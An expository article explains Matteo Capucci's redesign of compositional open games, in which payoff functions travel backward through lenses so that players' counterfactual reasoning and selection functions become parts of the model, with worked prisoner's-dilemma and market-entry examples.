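# Matteo Capucci's "Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games"

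## Open games and the missing players

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Open games let modelers build game-theoretic models out of smaller ones, roughly as programmers build software out of modules. In *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, Matteo Capucci of the University of Strathclyde redesigns open games so that the players' reasoning about what would have happened if they had played otherwise is part of the model. Capucci posted a first version in June 2022, and the final version appeared in a conference proceedings in 2023.

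"Diegetic" is a term from the study of narrative. Dialogue in a film is diegetic because it exists in the world of the story, while a voice-over or soundtrack is extra-diegetic because only the audience hears it. Capucci applies the distinction to models, calling a process diegetic if it belongs to the modelled system's dynamics and extra-diegetic if an outside analyst performs it on the system.

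### Strategies, payoffs and equilibria

A strategy is a player's plan for what to do in every possible situation. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player, and a payoff is a value, usually a number, that measures how good the result is for a player. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, use these payoffs, with player 1's number first:

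| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, since a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation gives both a higher payoff, but it is not an equilibrium because either player could go from 2 to 3 by defecting. This test relies on payoffs from plays that never happen. To know that defecting is right for player 1, someone has to calculate the 0 that player 1 would have received by cooperating. Capucci's paper is about where in the model that calculation happens.

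Classical game theory studies each game as a single whole. Games are hard to split into parts because the behaviour of the whole does not follow in any simple way from the behaviour of the pieces. Ghani and colleagues give the example of the prisoner's dilemma, where the two players would cooperate if they acted as one agent. They therefore analyse each piece relative to a context, which supplies the piece's players with the history so far and condenses everything still to come into a single payoff function. A context can represent other players as well as the rules of the game.

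### Lenses

The mathematical device underneath open games is the lens, a pair of functions. One function runs forwards, X → Y, and turns a state into a new state. The other runs backwards, X × R → S, and turns feedback on the new state into feedback on the old one. (X × R means that this function takes two inputs, one from X and one from R.)

Ghani and colleagues explain the backward direction with a story about buying champagne. You give money to a friend who knows about wine and ask for a bottle. The friend looks at the money (X) and places an order (Y). Something comes back from the shop (R), and the friend hands something on to you (S). If we add that the friend must also return the right change, the backward function needs X as well as R, because the friend has to remember how much money you handed over.

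Two lenses can be joined end to end when what the first sends out and gets back matches what the second takes in and returns. Suppose the shop is also a lens, which passes the friend's order to an importer. The forward functions run first, turning your money into the friend's order and that order into the shop's. The backward functions then run in the opposite order. The shop turns the importer's delivery into something for the friend, who turns that into something for you. If f and f♯ are the friend's forward and backward functions, and g and g♯ are the shop's, then a starting state x and a final piece of feedback q produce f♯(x, g♯(f(x), q)). Lenses can also be composed side by side, so that they run independently, and this is how the theory represents simultaneous moves.

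### From open games to open games with agency

Jules Hedges's doctoral thesis, *Towards compositional game theory* (2016), introduced open games. It defined an open game as a set of strategy profiles with a play function, a coplay function and a best-response function. The play function turns what the players observe into their moves. The coplay function converts a payoff from later in the game into a payoff for whatever came earlier. The best-response function takes a context and a strategy profile and returns the profiles in which every player responds to the others as well as possible. An equilibrium is a profile that is a best response to itself.

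Hedges called coplay "probably the most mysterious part of the definition" and held that the rule for composing two coplay functions was hard or impossible to justify by intuition. The computer scientist Jeremy Gibbons partly cleared this up by noticing the connection with lenses. For a fixed strategy profile, play and coplay are the forward and backward halves of a lens, and the composition rule is the formula at the end of the champagne example. Ghani and colleagues accordingly describe an open game as a family of lenses, one for each strategy profile, together with a best-response relation.

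This version still had no explicit players. It treated each decision and the person making it as one thing, which caused trouble whenever one person made several decisions in the same game. Capucci and his colleagues set out to fix this in two papers from 2021. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) proposed a general framework for systems that somebody steers, covering neural networks as well as games. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) worked out the case of games in detail.

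Both papers use parametric lenses, which are lenses with an extra input, through which a controller makes a choice, and an extra output, through which feedback returns to the controller. In diagrams, the game unfolds from left to right and the controller's wires stick out of the top. A modeller can therefore describe how the game unfolds first and decide afterwards who is playing it. In the cybernetics paper, Capucci and colleagues show the benefit with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who each control one choice and maximise their own payoff both defect, whereas a single player who controls both choices and maximises the sum of the payoffs chooses mutual cooperation, which is worth 4 in total on the numbers above, against 3 or 2 for the alternatives.

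An open game with agency then consists of three pieces of data:

- a play function, Ω × X → Y, which takes a strategy profile from Ω and a state from X and returns a move in Y;
- a coplay function, Ω × X × R → S × ℧, which takes the profile, the state and a payoff from R, and returns one piece of feedback for the earlier part of the game (in S) and another for the players (in ℧);
- a selection function, (Ω → ℧) → Pow(Ω), which takes a function assigning a reward to every strategy profile and returns the set of acceptable profiles.

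Pow(Ω) is the set of all subsets of Ω. The symbol ℧ is an upside-down omega and is pronounced "coméga". Play and coplay form a parametric lens called the arena. The selection function describes what the players want. For a single player, it is usually argmax, which returns the options with the highest payoff.

### How an analyst finds the equilibria

Finding the equilibria of such a game takes three steps. First, the analyst closes the game with a context, which consists of an initial state x̄ in X and a payoff function u : Y → R. Next, the analyst collapses the closed arena to a function k : Ω → ℧. For each strategy profile ω, the play function gives a move, u gives the payoff of that move, and coplay turns that payoff into the players' reward, k(ω). Last, the analyst applies the selection function to k to get the set of equilibria.

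In the prisoner's dilemma there is nothing to observe, so X has one element. A strategy profile is a pair of moves, and coplay passes the pair of payoffs directly to the players, so the function k is the payoff table. The selection function for the whole game combines one argmax for each player using a rule called the Nash product. This rule keeps a pair of moves if each player's move is among the best available with the other's held fixed. Of the four pairs, only mutual defection meets this condition.

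The procedure gives the right answers in general. In the paper on extensive form games, Capucci and colleagues proved that its results coincide with the Nash equilibria of games written as payoff tables and of games written as trees of successive moves, including trees in which a player does not know exactly what has happened so far. So the equilibria were not in dispute when Capucci returned to the framework a year later to address a problem with how it represents games.

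### Three complaints

Capucci's first complaint is that coplay has no well-defined role. The definition distinguishes three kinds of payoff (R, S and ℧), but they rarely differ in practice. Coplay is often an identity function, which returns its input unchanged, or a discard, which throws its input away. The earlier papers support this. In *Compositional Game Theory*, the coplay function of a basic decision always discards. In the 2021 translation of game trees, the coplay function of a single decision copies the payoff, giving one copy to the player and sending the other back to whoever moved before. When coplay does so little, it is hard to explain to a newcomer why the theory needs a backward pass.

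There is at least one case where coplay does real work. Hedges describes a person who makes the same kind of choice over and over, and for whom each later payoff is worth less by a factor β between 0 and 1. At each stage coplay takes the total value of all the later stages, multiplies it by β, adds the payoff of the current stage, and sends the result back to the stage before. But Hedges also remarks that this is the only complete game in the thesis that uses coplay in a nontrivial way, which rather supports Capucci's point. (Capucci's own replacement sends whole payoff functions backwards instead of single payoffs.)

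The paper's title refers to its next complaint, that the arena's dynamics include the moves and the distribution of payoffs but not the analysis that picks out the equilibria. In a run of the prisoner's dilemma where both players defect, coplay sends a payoff of 1 back to each. That run doesn't include the 0 that player 1 would have got by cooperating. The selection function has access to the 0 only because the analyst has run the arena on all four strategy profiles and put the results into k. Capucci calls this comparison of payoffs extra-diegetic because it happens outside the arena's dynamics.

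In both the 2021 framework and Capucci's new one, an analyst supplies the payoff function from outside, but Capucci wants to bring players' use of that function inside the framework.

Keeping the selection function outside also has a practical drawback, which Capucci and colleagues had already described in 2021. Most operations that combine or modify arenas have no counterpart for selection functions. In their recipe, the modeller therefore adds the players' preferences last, after finishing the arena.

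The last complaint, that "open games with agency" have no agents, requires a little category theory to explain. A category consists of objects and morphisms. Here, an object is a type of thing that can pass along a wire, and a morphism is a process that turns what arrives on one wire into what leaves on another. In a diagram, objects label the wires and morphisms are the boxes between them. An object determines which processes can connect to a wire, much as a socket's voltage determines which appliances can be plugged in, but only a morphism can transform what the wire carries.

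The general framework in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* represents agents as morphisms. An agent acts on a system by reparameterisation, in which the modeller attaches a component to the controller's wires at the top, and this component sends choices down and receives feedback. Neural networks fit this description well. The network is the arena, its adjustable weights are the controller's choice, and the optimiser is a separate box that takes in the current weights and the feedback and outputs new weights.

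Games do not fit it. The same paper treats the selection function and the pair of sets Ω and ℧ as a single object, so the players' preferences become part of the label on the wire, and no box sits on top of the arena to act on them. Its authors were partly aware of this at the time. They draw selection functions as boxes, but note in a footnote that this part of the drawing is informal and that the functions could be regarded as mere decoration on the boundary. Capucci gives Bruno Gavranović, a co-author of that 2021 paper, much of the credit for pressing the objection, because he kept insisting that the group's use of selection functions was conceptually flawed. Capucci writes that their conversations eventually led to the new work.

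Redrawing the selection function as a box would not have been enough, because the types do not match. In each run the arena returns one reward to the controller, an element of ℧. But a selection function takes as input a function from Ω to ℧, which gives a reward for every strategy profile, including those nobody played. So before players can become components of the game, their feedback has to contain much more than the payoff they actually got.

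## How payoff functions travel back through a game

A player looking for a best response needs to know the payoff of every option, so Capucci makes each backward wire carry a payoff function instead of a single payoff. This function assigns a payoff to every option at that point in the game.

Let P be the set of possible payoffs. In a two-player game, each element of P is a pair of numbers, one per player. P^Y is the set of all functions from Y to P. The wires that carried elements of R, S and ℧ now carry elements of P^Y, P^X and P^Ω, so the players' feedback is now the kind of input that a selection function needs. Topos Institute's *A dynamic monoidal category for strategic games* (2022), a blog post that came out of conversations with Capucci, writes this change as replacing the pair (A, A′) with (A, A′^A), where A is the set of positions at some point in the game and A′ is the set of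 payoffs.

### Deriving coplay from play

Suppose first that nobody makes a choice, so that a stage of the game is a function f : X → Y. We can then move any payoff function u on Y, at the end of the stage, back to X, at its beginning. The resulting payoff function on X, written u∘f, applies f and then u. For example, if f gives the arrival time of each train and u gives the value of each arrival time to a traveller, then u∘f gives the value of each train to that traveller.

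Capucci writes P* for the operation that turns f into a lens in this way. The forward part of the lens is f, and the backward part is u ↦ u∘f. (The backward part of a lens also has access to the current state x, but this one doesn't use it.)

P* is a functor, meaning a translation between categories that respects composition. If a second stage g : Y → Z follows f, we can send a payoff function u on Z back through g and then through f, or send it back once through the combined stage. Either way, the result is x ↦ u(g(f(x))).

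This gives coplay the well-defined role it lacked, which is to convert payoff functions on later states into payoff functions on earlier ones. Play determines coplay completely, so the modeller has no decisions to make about it. In the slides for a July 2022 talk, Capucci distinguishes a game's "model dynamics", which the modeller specifies, from its "counterfactual dynamics", which the players live in.

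### The Nashator

Once there are players, the play function Ω × X → Y takes both a strategy profile and a state. Composing u with play gives a function on Ω × X, which we can picture as a table with a row for each strategy profile and a column for each state. The feedback has to leave the stage by two wires, one going up to the player and one going left to the previous stage. These wires need to carry different slices of the table, because the player at this stage can change only the strategy, while whoever moved earlier can change the state but not this player's strategy.

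The Nashator does the slicing. For any two sets X and Y, it is the map

(x̄, ȳ, u) ↦ (u(−, ȳ), u(x̄, −)).

A bar marks a value from the current run of the game, and a dash marks an input left open. So u(−, ȳ) is a function of x alone, with the second input fixed at ȳ. The Topos Institute describes the map as picking out a row and a column of a payoff matrix, of the kind used to find Nash equilibria.

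A backward function that receives only u cannot pick out the current row and column. In a lens, the backward function also receives the state from the forward pass, which identifies them. Capucci points out that the Nashator can only exist because P* produces lenses.

Putting the two pieces together gives the backward pass of one stage of a game:

(ω̄, x̄, u) ↦ (u(play(−, x̄)), u(play(ω̄, −))).

First, P* composes u with play to get the whole table. Then the Nashator cuts the table at the current strategy ω̄ and the current state x̄. The first function goes up to the player, who can use it to try out other strategies in the state x̄. The second goes left to the previous stage, with ω̄ built into it. (The paper's version of this formula lists the two inputs of play in the opposite order from its own definition of play. The order here follows the definition.)

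### An entry game

Consider a firm that is deciding whether to enter a market where another firm already operates. If the entrant stays out, the game ends. If it comes in, the incumbent either fights, for instance with a price war, or accommodates the newcomer. The entrant's payoff comes first:

| Outcome | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Out | 0, 2 |
| In, then Fight | −1, −1 |
| In, then Accommodate | 1, 1 |

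The game has two stages. In the first, the entrant's strategy is Out or In, and the play function passes it on as the new state. In the second, the incumbent's strategy is Fight or Accommodate, which is a plan for what to do if the entrant chooses In. If the state is Out, the play function returns the outcome Out regardless of this plan.

Suppose the strategy profile is (Out, Fight). The forward pass produces the state Out and then the outcome Out. The payoff function u, which the analyst supplied as part of the context, then starts to travel back from the right-hand end.

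At stage two, P* composes u with the play function, which gives this table:

| | State Out | State In |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |
| Accommodate | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The current state is Out and the current strategy is Fight. The Nashator sends the Out column up to the incumbent. This column is a constant function, with value (0, 2) for both strategies, because the incumbent's plan makes no difference if nobody enters. The Nashator also sends the Fight row, which is the function Out ↦ (0, 2), In ↦ (−1, −1), back to stage one.

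In stage one, the entrant's strategy becomes the state, so the entrant receives the same function, Out ↦ (0, 2), In ↦ (−1, −1). This function includes the payoff of −1 that the entrant would have received by entering, even though it stayed out. In the 2021 framework, this run would have returned only the pair (0, 2).

The same calculation for all four profiles gives:

| Profile | Entrant receives | Incumbent receives |
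|---|---|---|
| Out, Fight | Out ↦ (0, 2), In ↦ (−1, −1) | Fight ↦ (0, 2), Accommodate ↦ (0, 2) |
| Out, Accommodate | Out ↦ (0, 2), In ↦ (1, 1) | Fight ↦ (0, 2), Accommodate ↦ (0, 2) |
| In, Fight | Out ↦ (0, 2), In ↦ (−1, −1) | Fight ↦ (−1, −1), Accommodate ↦ (1, 1) |
| In, Accommodate | Out ↦ (0, 2), In ↦ (1, 1) | Fight ↦ (−1, −1), Accommodate ↦ (1, 1) |

What the entrant receives depends only on the incumbent's strategy, and vice versa. Capucci derives this for any game in which two players move in succession. If the first player has the strategy ω̄ and the play function play₁, the second has ξ̄ and play₂, and the initial state is x̄, then they receive

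- first player: ω ↦ u(play₂(ξ̄, play₁(ω, x̄)));
- second player: ξ ↦ u(play₂(ξ, play₁(ω̄, x̄))).

The modeller never writes these functions down. They come out of composing the two stages as lenses.

In the slides, Capucci loosely describes this process as backward induction. In textbook backward induction, the analyst starts from the last move, works out what the last player would prefer in each state, and assumes that choice when analysing the move before. In the entry game, the incumbent prefers accommodating (1) to fighting (−1), so the analyst assumes that entering leads to payoffs of (1, 1). The arena doesn't take the incumbent's preference into account. It sends back (−1, −1) whenever the profile contains Fight, even though the incumbent would be worse off carrying out the threat.

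### Competitors and coalitions

Lifting a play function means turning it into an arena by adding this backward pass, an operation Capucci calls Para(P*). When a game has several stages, the modeller can lift them in two ways, which give different games. The modeller can lift each stage separately and then join the resulting arenas, as in the entry game, or join the play functions first and then lift the combined function.

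The prisoner's dilemma shows how, here with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

We can treat this as a two-stage game in which player 2 moves second without seeing player 1's move. If we lift the game whole, the controller's wire carries one payoff function for pairs of moves, which is the entire table. If we lift it piece by piece, each player gets a separate function. For example, if both players defect, player 1 receives the function Cooperate ↦ (0, 5), Defect ↦ (1, 1), and player 2 receives Cooperate ↦ (5, 0), Defect ↦ (1, 1).

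Neither function includes the pair (3, 3), because both players would have to change their moves to reach it from mutual defection, and each function covers changes by only one player. Capucci therefore reads the game lifted whole as one in which the two players form a coalition and act as a single player, who can consider joint changes of strategy. The game lifted piece by piece has two competing players.

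Attaching the Nashator to the controller's side of the arena that we lifted whole converts the first game into the second. The Nashator takes in the table and returns the two slices. Capucci says that coalitions can always be broken "canonically", meaning that the modeller has no arbitrary choices to make, because the current strategy profile determines which slices to take.

There is no canonical way to recover the table from the slices. If we changed the (3, 3) in the table to (100, 100), the slices at mutual defection would stay the same. The slices leave out more of the table in larger games. If each player has ten strategies, the two slices contain only 19 of the table's 100 entries.

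Capucci's own explanation is that a coalition must agree on how to divide payoffs among its members, and that the game doesn't determine this agreement. In their paper on extensive form games, Capucci and colleagues model a coalition by merging two players into one and adding up their rewards. That is the modeller's choice, and other choices lead to different behaviour. With the payoffs above, a coalition that maximises the sum picks mutual cooperation, worth 6. A coalition that counts player 1's payoff twice would have player 1 defect while player 2 cooperates, since that is worth 10 and mutual cooperation is worth only 9.

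Capucci calls Para(P*) a lax functor because of this mismatch between the two ways of lifting. An ordinary functor gives the same result whether we compose before or after translating. With a lax functor the results may differ, but there is a map from one to the other, which may not be reversible. Here that map is the Nashator. P* by itself composes without any mismatch, as the calculation with f and g showed. The mismatch appears once the stages have players, because lifting a stage separately means cutting its table. Topos Institute calls its own version of the structure "relaxed" because the Nashator can't be reversed. Capucci blames the laxness for the complexity of even small games.

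### A player who moves twice

Lifting piece by piece also fails when one player acts at more than one stage. Suppose player 1 moves, then player 2, then player 1 again. Lifting the three stages separately gives three payoff functions, two of them for player 1. One covers changes to the first move with the last move fixed, and the other covers changes to the last move with the first fixed. Neither covers a change to both, so the construction in effect splits player 1 into two players who can't coordinate.

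An example from Capucci and colleagues shows that giving two decisions to the same player can change a game's equilibria. In their game tree, three players each choose once between L and R, and players 1 and 3 always get the same reward. Everyone choosing L is an equilibrium, which pays players 1, 2 and 3 rewards of 1, 3 and 1. If player 1 takes over player 3's decision and the tree otherwise stays the same, everyone choosing L is no longer an equilibrium, because player 1 can do better by switching both decisions to R.

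We can't repair the split afterwards, since putting player 1 back together would mean forming a coalition. Capucci therefore does things in a different order:

1. Join the three play functions and lift the result whole. This gives one payoff function on Ω × Ξ × Ω, where Ω contains player 1's strategies and Ξ contains player 2's. A strategy in Ω is a plan for both of player 1's moves.
2. Attach a component that copies player 1's strategy, so that the same plan governs the first and third stages. On the way back, it turns the payoff function on Ω × Ξ × Ω into one on Ω × Ξ, by using the same ω in both places.
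3. Attach the Nashator to separate player 1 from player 2.

Player 1 now receives a function on complete plans and can compare changes to both moves at once. But the modeller has to know which decisions belong to the same person before deciding how to lift the game.

### Closing the game

Analysing a game still requires closing it with a context. The initial state works as before. Previously, the payoff function u : Z → P turned the game's outcome into a single payoff, but now the right-hand end of the arena needs a whole payoff function. Capucci offers two ways to provide it.

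The simpler way is to send back u itself, whatever the outcome. The entry game above used this constant closing. The players' feedback still varies with the strategy profile, because the profile determines which slices of u the Nashators take.

The alternative is to send back regret. If the outcome is z̄, the arena receives the function

z ↦ u(z) − u(z̄),

which compares every possible outcome with the actual one. This requires payoffs that we can subtract, as we can with numbers or pairs of numbers. Suppose that the profile in the entry game is (In, Fight), which pays (−1, −1). The closings then give:

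| | Constant closing | Regret closing |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant receives | Out ↦ (0, 2), In ↦ (−1, −1) | Out ↦ (1, 3), In ↦ (0, 0) |
| Incumbent receives | Fight ↦ (−1, −1), Accommodate ↦ (1, 1) | Fight ↦ (0, 0), Accommodate ↦ (2, 2) |

In the regret column, the entrant's first number for Out shows directly that staying out would have been better by 1. The current strategy always scores 0.

Both closings give the same best responses for players who maximise their own payoffs. The actual payoff u(z̄) doesn't change while a player compares options, so regret subtracts the same amount from each of them, which doesn't change which one is best. The closings can give different results for other kinds of player. For example, a player who accepts any option with a payoff of at least 1 would reject both of the entrant's options under the constant closing but accept Out under the regret closing.

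Capucci finds regret the more convincing of the two, mostly because it resembles the derivatives that travel backwards in machine learning. Either way, Capucci advises leaving the arena open until the analysis, because a closed arena is hard to connect to anything else.

### One payoff set for everyone

Every game so far has used a single payoff set P. The published paper includes a warning about this that Capucci's earlier conference version lacks. Capucci writes that fixing P for all games "actually defeats the point of compositionality". Games with different numbers of players need different payoff sets. The entry game uses pairs of numbers, so we would have to rebuild it before connecting it to a game with a third firm, which needs triples. A single P also lets all the players observe everyone's payoffs. The entrant above learns what the incumbent would earn in each case, but has no use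 for that information if it only maximises its own payoff. Capucci says a better version of the theory exists, in which each object comes with its own payoffs, but uses a single P to simplify the exposition.

The July 2022 slides show what the better version looks like. There Capucci starts from a lens with both a play and a coplay function, so each set of states X comes with its own set of payoffs S. The construction replaces the pair (X, S) with (X, S^X), and its backward part is

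u ↦ (x ↦ coplay(x, u(play(x)))).

For every possible x, we run play, look up the payoff of the result, and use coplay to convert that payoff into one of the earlier type. The Nashator now sends each side only its own payoffs. In the entry game at (Out, Fight), the entrant receives only the function Out ↦ 0, In ↦ −1, and the incumbent receives 2 for either strategy.

In the version from the slides, the modeller again writes a coplay function, which can be useful. With a single P, payoffs pass back through the stages unchanged, so a discount on later payoffs, like Hedges's, would have to be built into u from the start. Coplay can instead apply the discount at each stage, both to the payoffs the players got and to those they could have had.

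## How players and their goals are attached

The 2021 framework left selection functions outside the arena. Capucci can now turn them into components that the modeller attaches to the controller's wires, because each player receives a whole payoff function.

### Selection lenses

A selection function, which now has the type P^Ω → Pow(Ω), can accept several strategies or none. Its type is almost that of the backward part of a lens. The only difference is that a lens's backward part also receives the state from the forward pass, which here is the player's current strategy. Capucci therefore uses a selection lens with two parts:

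- a forward part, Ω → Ω, which passes the current strategy down to the arena;
- a backward part, Ω × P^Ω → Pow(Ω), which takes the current strategy and a payoff function and returns the acceptable strategies.

If player i maximises their own payoff, the backward part is (ω̄ᵢ, u) ↦ argmax uᵢ, where uᵢ is player i's entry in the list of payoffs. This rule does not depend on the current strategy, but other rules could.

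A selection lens is a morphism, so the game now has a box on top of the arena that acts as a player. Capucci presents this as realizing an idea from earlier work by Hedges and colleagues, that agents are their selection functions.

### Assembling the players

Suppose the modeller has lifted the arena whole, so that one payoff function on strategy profiles comes up the controller's wire. The player system processes it in three steps:

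1. The Nashator splits the payoff function u into one function per player. With N players, player i receives u(ω̄₁, …, −, …, ω̄_N), in which every strategy except player i's own is fixed.
2. The selection lenses, which sit side by side and run independently, each turn one of these functions into a set Aᵢ of acceptable strategies.
3. A final component combines the sets into A₁ × … × A_N, which contains every profile that takes one strategy from each set.

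(If the modeller has lifted the arena piece by piece, the arena has already split the feedback and the first step is unnecessary.)

In the entry game at (Out, Fight), the entrant's own payoffs are 0 for Out and −1 for In, so it selects {Out}. The incumbent gets 2 from either action, so it selects {Fight, Accommodate}. The system therefore returns {(Out, Fight), (Out, Accommodate)}.

In the 2021 framework, Capucci and colleagues did all of this with one formula, the Nash product. For two players with selection functions ε and η, and a function k that gives each pair of strategies a reward k₁ for player 1 and k₂ for player 2, it is

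(ε ⊠ η)(k) = {(x, y) : x ∈ ε(k₁(−, y)) and y ∈ η(k₂(x, −))}.

Capucci describes the three steps as a decomposition of this formula. The second step is the most important, and it just places lenses side by side, which works for any lenses.

The two constructions differ in what they return, however. The Nash product tests every pair (x, y) against itself and returns the pairs that pass, which are the equilibria. The player system starts from a current profile and returns the players' responses to it. In the entry game, the Nash product returns {(Out, Fight), (In, Accommodate)}. The player system can't return this set for any current profile, because it returns a product of sets, and a product that contains both of these pairs must also contain (Out, Accommodate) and (In, Fight). To recover the Nash product, we have to collect the profiles that belong to their own set of responses.

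The earlier conference version of Capucci's paper equated the player system with the Nash product and proved its main theorem by citing the 2021 result. The published version no longer equates them, and it calculates the system's output directly.

### Why the fixed points are Nash equilibria

Theorem 2.8, the main result of the published paper, is about games in normal form, meaning games written as payoff tables. Let G(ω̄) be the set of profiles that the closed game returns when the current profile is ω̄. Then ω̄ is a Nash equilibrium if and only if it is a fixed point of G, meaning ω̄ ∈ G(ω̄).

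Capucci proves the theorem by following ω̄ around the game. A payoff table has no sequence of moves, so the play function simply passes ω̄ on as the outcome. The constant closing sends back u. The Nashator gives player i the function u(ω̄₁, …, −, …, ω̄_N), and player i selects the strategies that maximise uᵢ. Combining the players' selections gives

G(ω̄) = {(ω₁, …, ω_N) : uᵢ(ω̄₁, …, ωᵢ, …, ω̄_N) ≥ uᵢ(ω̄₁, …, ω′ᵢ, …, ω̄_N) for every player i and every strategy ω′ᵢ}.

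These are the profiles in which every player responds as well as possible to ω̄. The profile ω̄ is one of them exactly when no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, that is, when ω̄ is a Nash equilibrium.

The paper doesn't work through any particular payoffs, but we can apply its formulas to the earlier examples. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is each player's best response to either move by the other, so G returns {(Defect, Defect)} for every profile, and mutual defection is its only fixed point.

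The entry game has two stages, but its arena gives each firm the same payoff function as a table of the four profiles would, so the argument still works. The results are:

| Current profile | Entrant selects | Incumbent selects | Fixed point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out, Fight | Out | Fight or Accommodate | Yes |
| Out, Accommodate | In | Fight or Accommodate | No |
| In, Fight | Out | Accommodate | No |
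| In, Accommodate | In | Accommodate | Yes |

The fixed point (Out, Fight) rests on a threat that the incumbent wouldn't carry out. Game theorists often exclude such equilibria by requiring subgame perfection, which means strategies must be best responses from every point in the game, even those the players never reach. (Out, Fight) fails this test, but the selection lenses don't exclude it, because in the state Out the incumbent receives a constant function and so has no reason to reject Fight.

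Textbook backward induction would leave only (In, Accommodate). The construction therefore finds Nash equilibria without enforcing subgame perfection, although Capucci's slides describe the feedback as backward induction. Capucci and colleagues had listed subgame-perfect equilibria as future work in 2021, but Capucci's paper doesn't address them.

Some games have no fixed point at all. In matching pennies, two players each choose Heads or Tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Applying G repeatedly gives

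(Heads, Heads) → (Heads, Tails) → (Tails, Tails) → (Tails, Heads) → (Heads, Heads).

At each profile, the losing player wants to switch. Repeated best responses therefore don't reliably find equilibria, even when equilibria exist. In the entry game, the firms can alternate forever between (Out, Accommodate) and (In, Fight) if the incumbent always picks Fight when it is indifferent.

Matching pennies does have an equilibrium if the players can randomise, with each choosing Heads half the time. Theorem 2.8 allows infinite sets of strategies, so we can get this equilibrium from it by taking a strategy to be a probability of choosing Heads and a payoff to be the expected winnings. At (½, ½), neither player can affect their own expected winnings, so G returns every profile, including (½, ½).

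### Changing what a player wants

A player's goal now has two parts. The payoff function specifies how much each outcome is worth, and the selection rule determines which options the player accepts given those payoffs. The system contains the rule and compares the options, but the analyst still supplies the payoff function from outside, and nothing in the construction explains where it comes from.

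The analyst also still has to search for fixed points. One run of the game gives the acceptable responses to one profile, so finding both equilibria of the entry game takes four runs.

Because each player is a separate component, the modeller can replace one player's rule without changing the arena or the other players. Suppose the entrant accepts any option with a payoff of at least 1, while the incumbent still maximises. If the incumbent's strategy is Fight, the entrant's options have payoffs of 0 and −1, so it accepts neither. If the incumbent's strategy is Accommodate, the entrant accepts only In. The only fixed point is now (In, Accommodate). The incumbent's threat is no less credible than before, and (Out, Fight) is no longer a fixed point only because a payoff of 0 no longer satisfies the entrant.

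The regret closing gives a player's current strategy a score of 0. A player that demands at least 1 therefore never accepts its current strategy, so the game has no fixed points. Theorem 2.8 covers maximising players and the constant closing.

A new rule can also change whose payoffs a player cares about. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose player 1 maximises the sum of both players' payoffs. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives a total of 6 and defecting gives 5. Against a defector, the totals are 5 and 2. Player 1 therefore always cooperates, while player 2 still defects. The only fixed point gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and player 2 a payoff of 5. If player 2 also maximises the sum, the only fixed point is mutual cooperation.

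This example depends on the single payoff set P, which lets the players see each other's payoffs. In the version from the slides, a modeller who wanted a player to care about others would have to build that concern into the player's own payoffs.

### Strategies that include preferences

All the rules above ignore the current strategy, but a selection lens can use it, so different strategies can have different standards for what is acceptable. Capucci therefore suggests that an element of Ω could encode a player's preferences, such as aversion to risk, as well as a plan of action. He compares this to the types that the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967 for games of incomplete information, in which players lack some relevant facts about the game or each other. *Bayesian Open Games* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2023) extends the older open games to such situations. It gives the example of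 a government trying to buy toxic assets from banks, where the banks know how little the assets are worth but the government may not.

For instance, an entrant's strategy could be a pair such as (Out, cautious) or (In, bold), and its selection rule could use the second entry as the entrant's tolerance for risk. But the rule returns a set of these pairs, so the modeller must also specify whether the entrant can change its attitude or only its plan. Harsanyi's types also include beliefs about the other players, which the basic selection lens doesn't provide. Capucci makes the comparison in a short remark, without developing it into a theory of incomplete information.

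### Composing equilibria

The older open games had a rule for composing equilibria, which Capucci calls their key strength. Suppose a game with strategy σ leads into a game with strategy τ. The pair (σ, τ) is an equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- σ is an equilibrium of the earlier game, using the payoff function that comes back through the later game when its players use τ;
- τ is an equilibrium of the later game, starting from the state that σ produces.

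In the entry game, (Out, Fight) qualifies because staying out is the entrant's best response to Fight, and the incumbent does equally well by fighting or accommodating when the entrant stays out.

For the new games, Capucci identifies the equilibria of a complete game (Theorem 2.8) but doesn't derive a rule for obtaining them from the equilibria of its parts. He promises a general framework from which such a rule would follow automatically. He also leaves for later a notion of morphism between games, which would let us compare games, and the study of games whose players are not in equilibrium. In a remark, he proposes replacing Pow(Ω) with probability distributions to get stochastic games, but he doesn't work out the details.

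Capucci (2022) presented some of this work in a December 2022 talk, *From categorical systems theory to categorical cybernetics*, which showed how the composition result works for simpler systems, machines that update an internal state in response to inputs. The fixed points of such a machine correspond to maps into it from a trivial machine with only one state. The trivial machine always stays in that state, so a map can send it only to a state where the other machine can also stay. The general theory then relates a machine's fixed points to those of a larger system built from it. Capucci wanted the same for Nash equilibria and listed three ingredients that this would require, but had time to present only one.

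*Constructing triple categories of cybernetic processes* (Capucci and Myers, 2023) gives a general construction of maps between systems that have a controller. With these maps, a Nash equilibrium corresponds to a map from the trivial system into the game. They provide the promised description of equilibria and a candidate for morphisms of games. The abstract for this talk leaves part of the general theory for future work and doesn't include a rule for composing equilibria.

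No later paper seems to complete the project. nLab, a wiki about category theory, has a partial list of Capucci's work, last revised in March 2026, that doesn't include one. Capucci's home page describes the foundations of categorical game theory as "almost done" but lists the subject under "Dormant research".

### Approximate equilibria

Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, still uses selection functions to study approximate equilibria, which are useful when exact ones require too much computation or the payoffs are uncertain. For any selection function s, Ghani defines a more permissive one, T_ε s, which accepts an option if s would accept it after some change of at most ε to each payoff.

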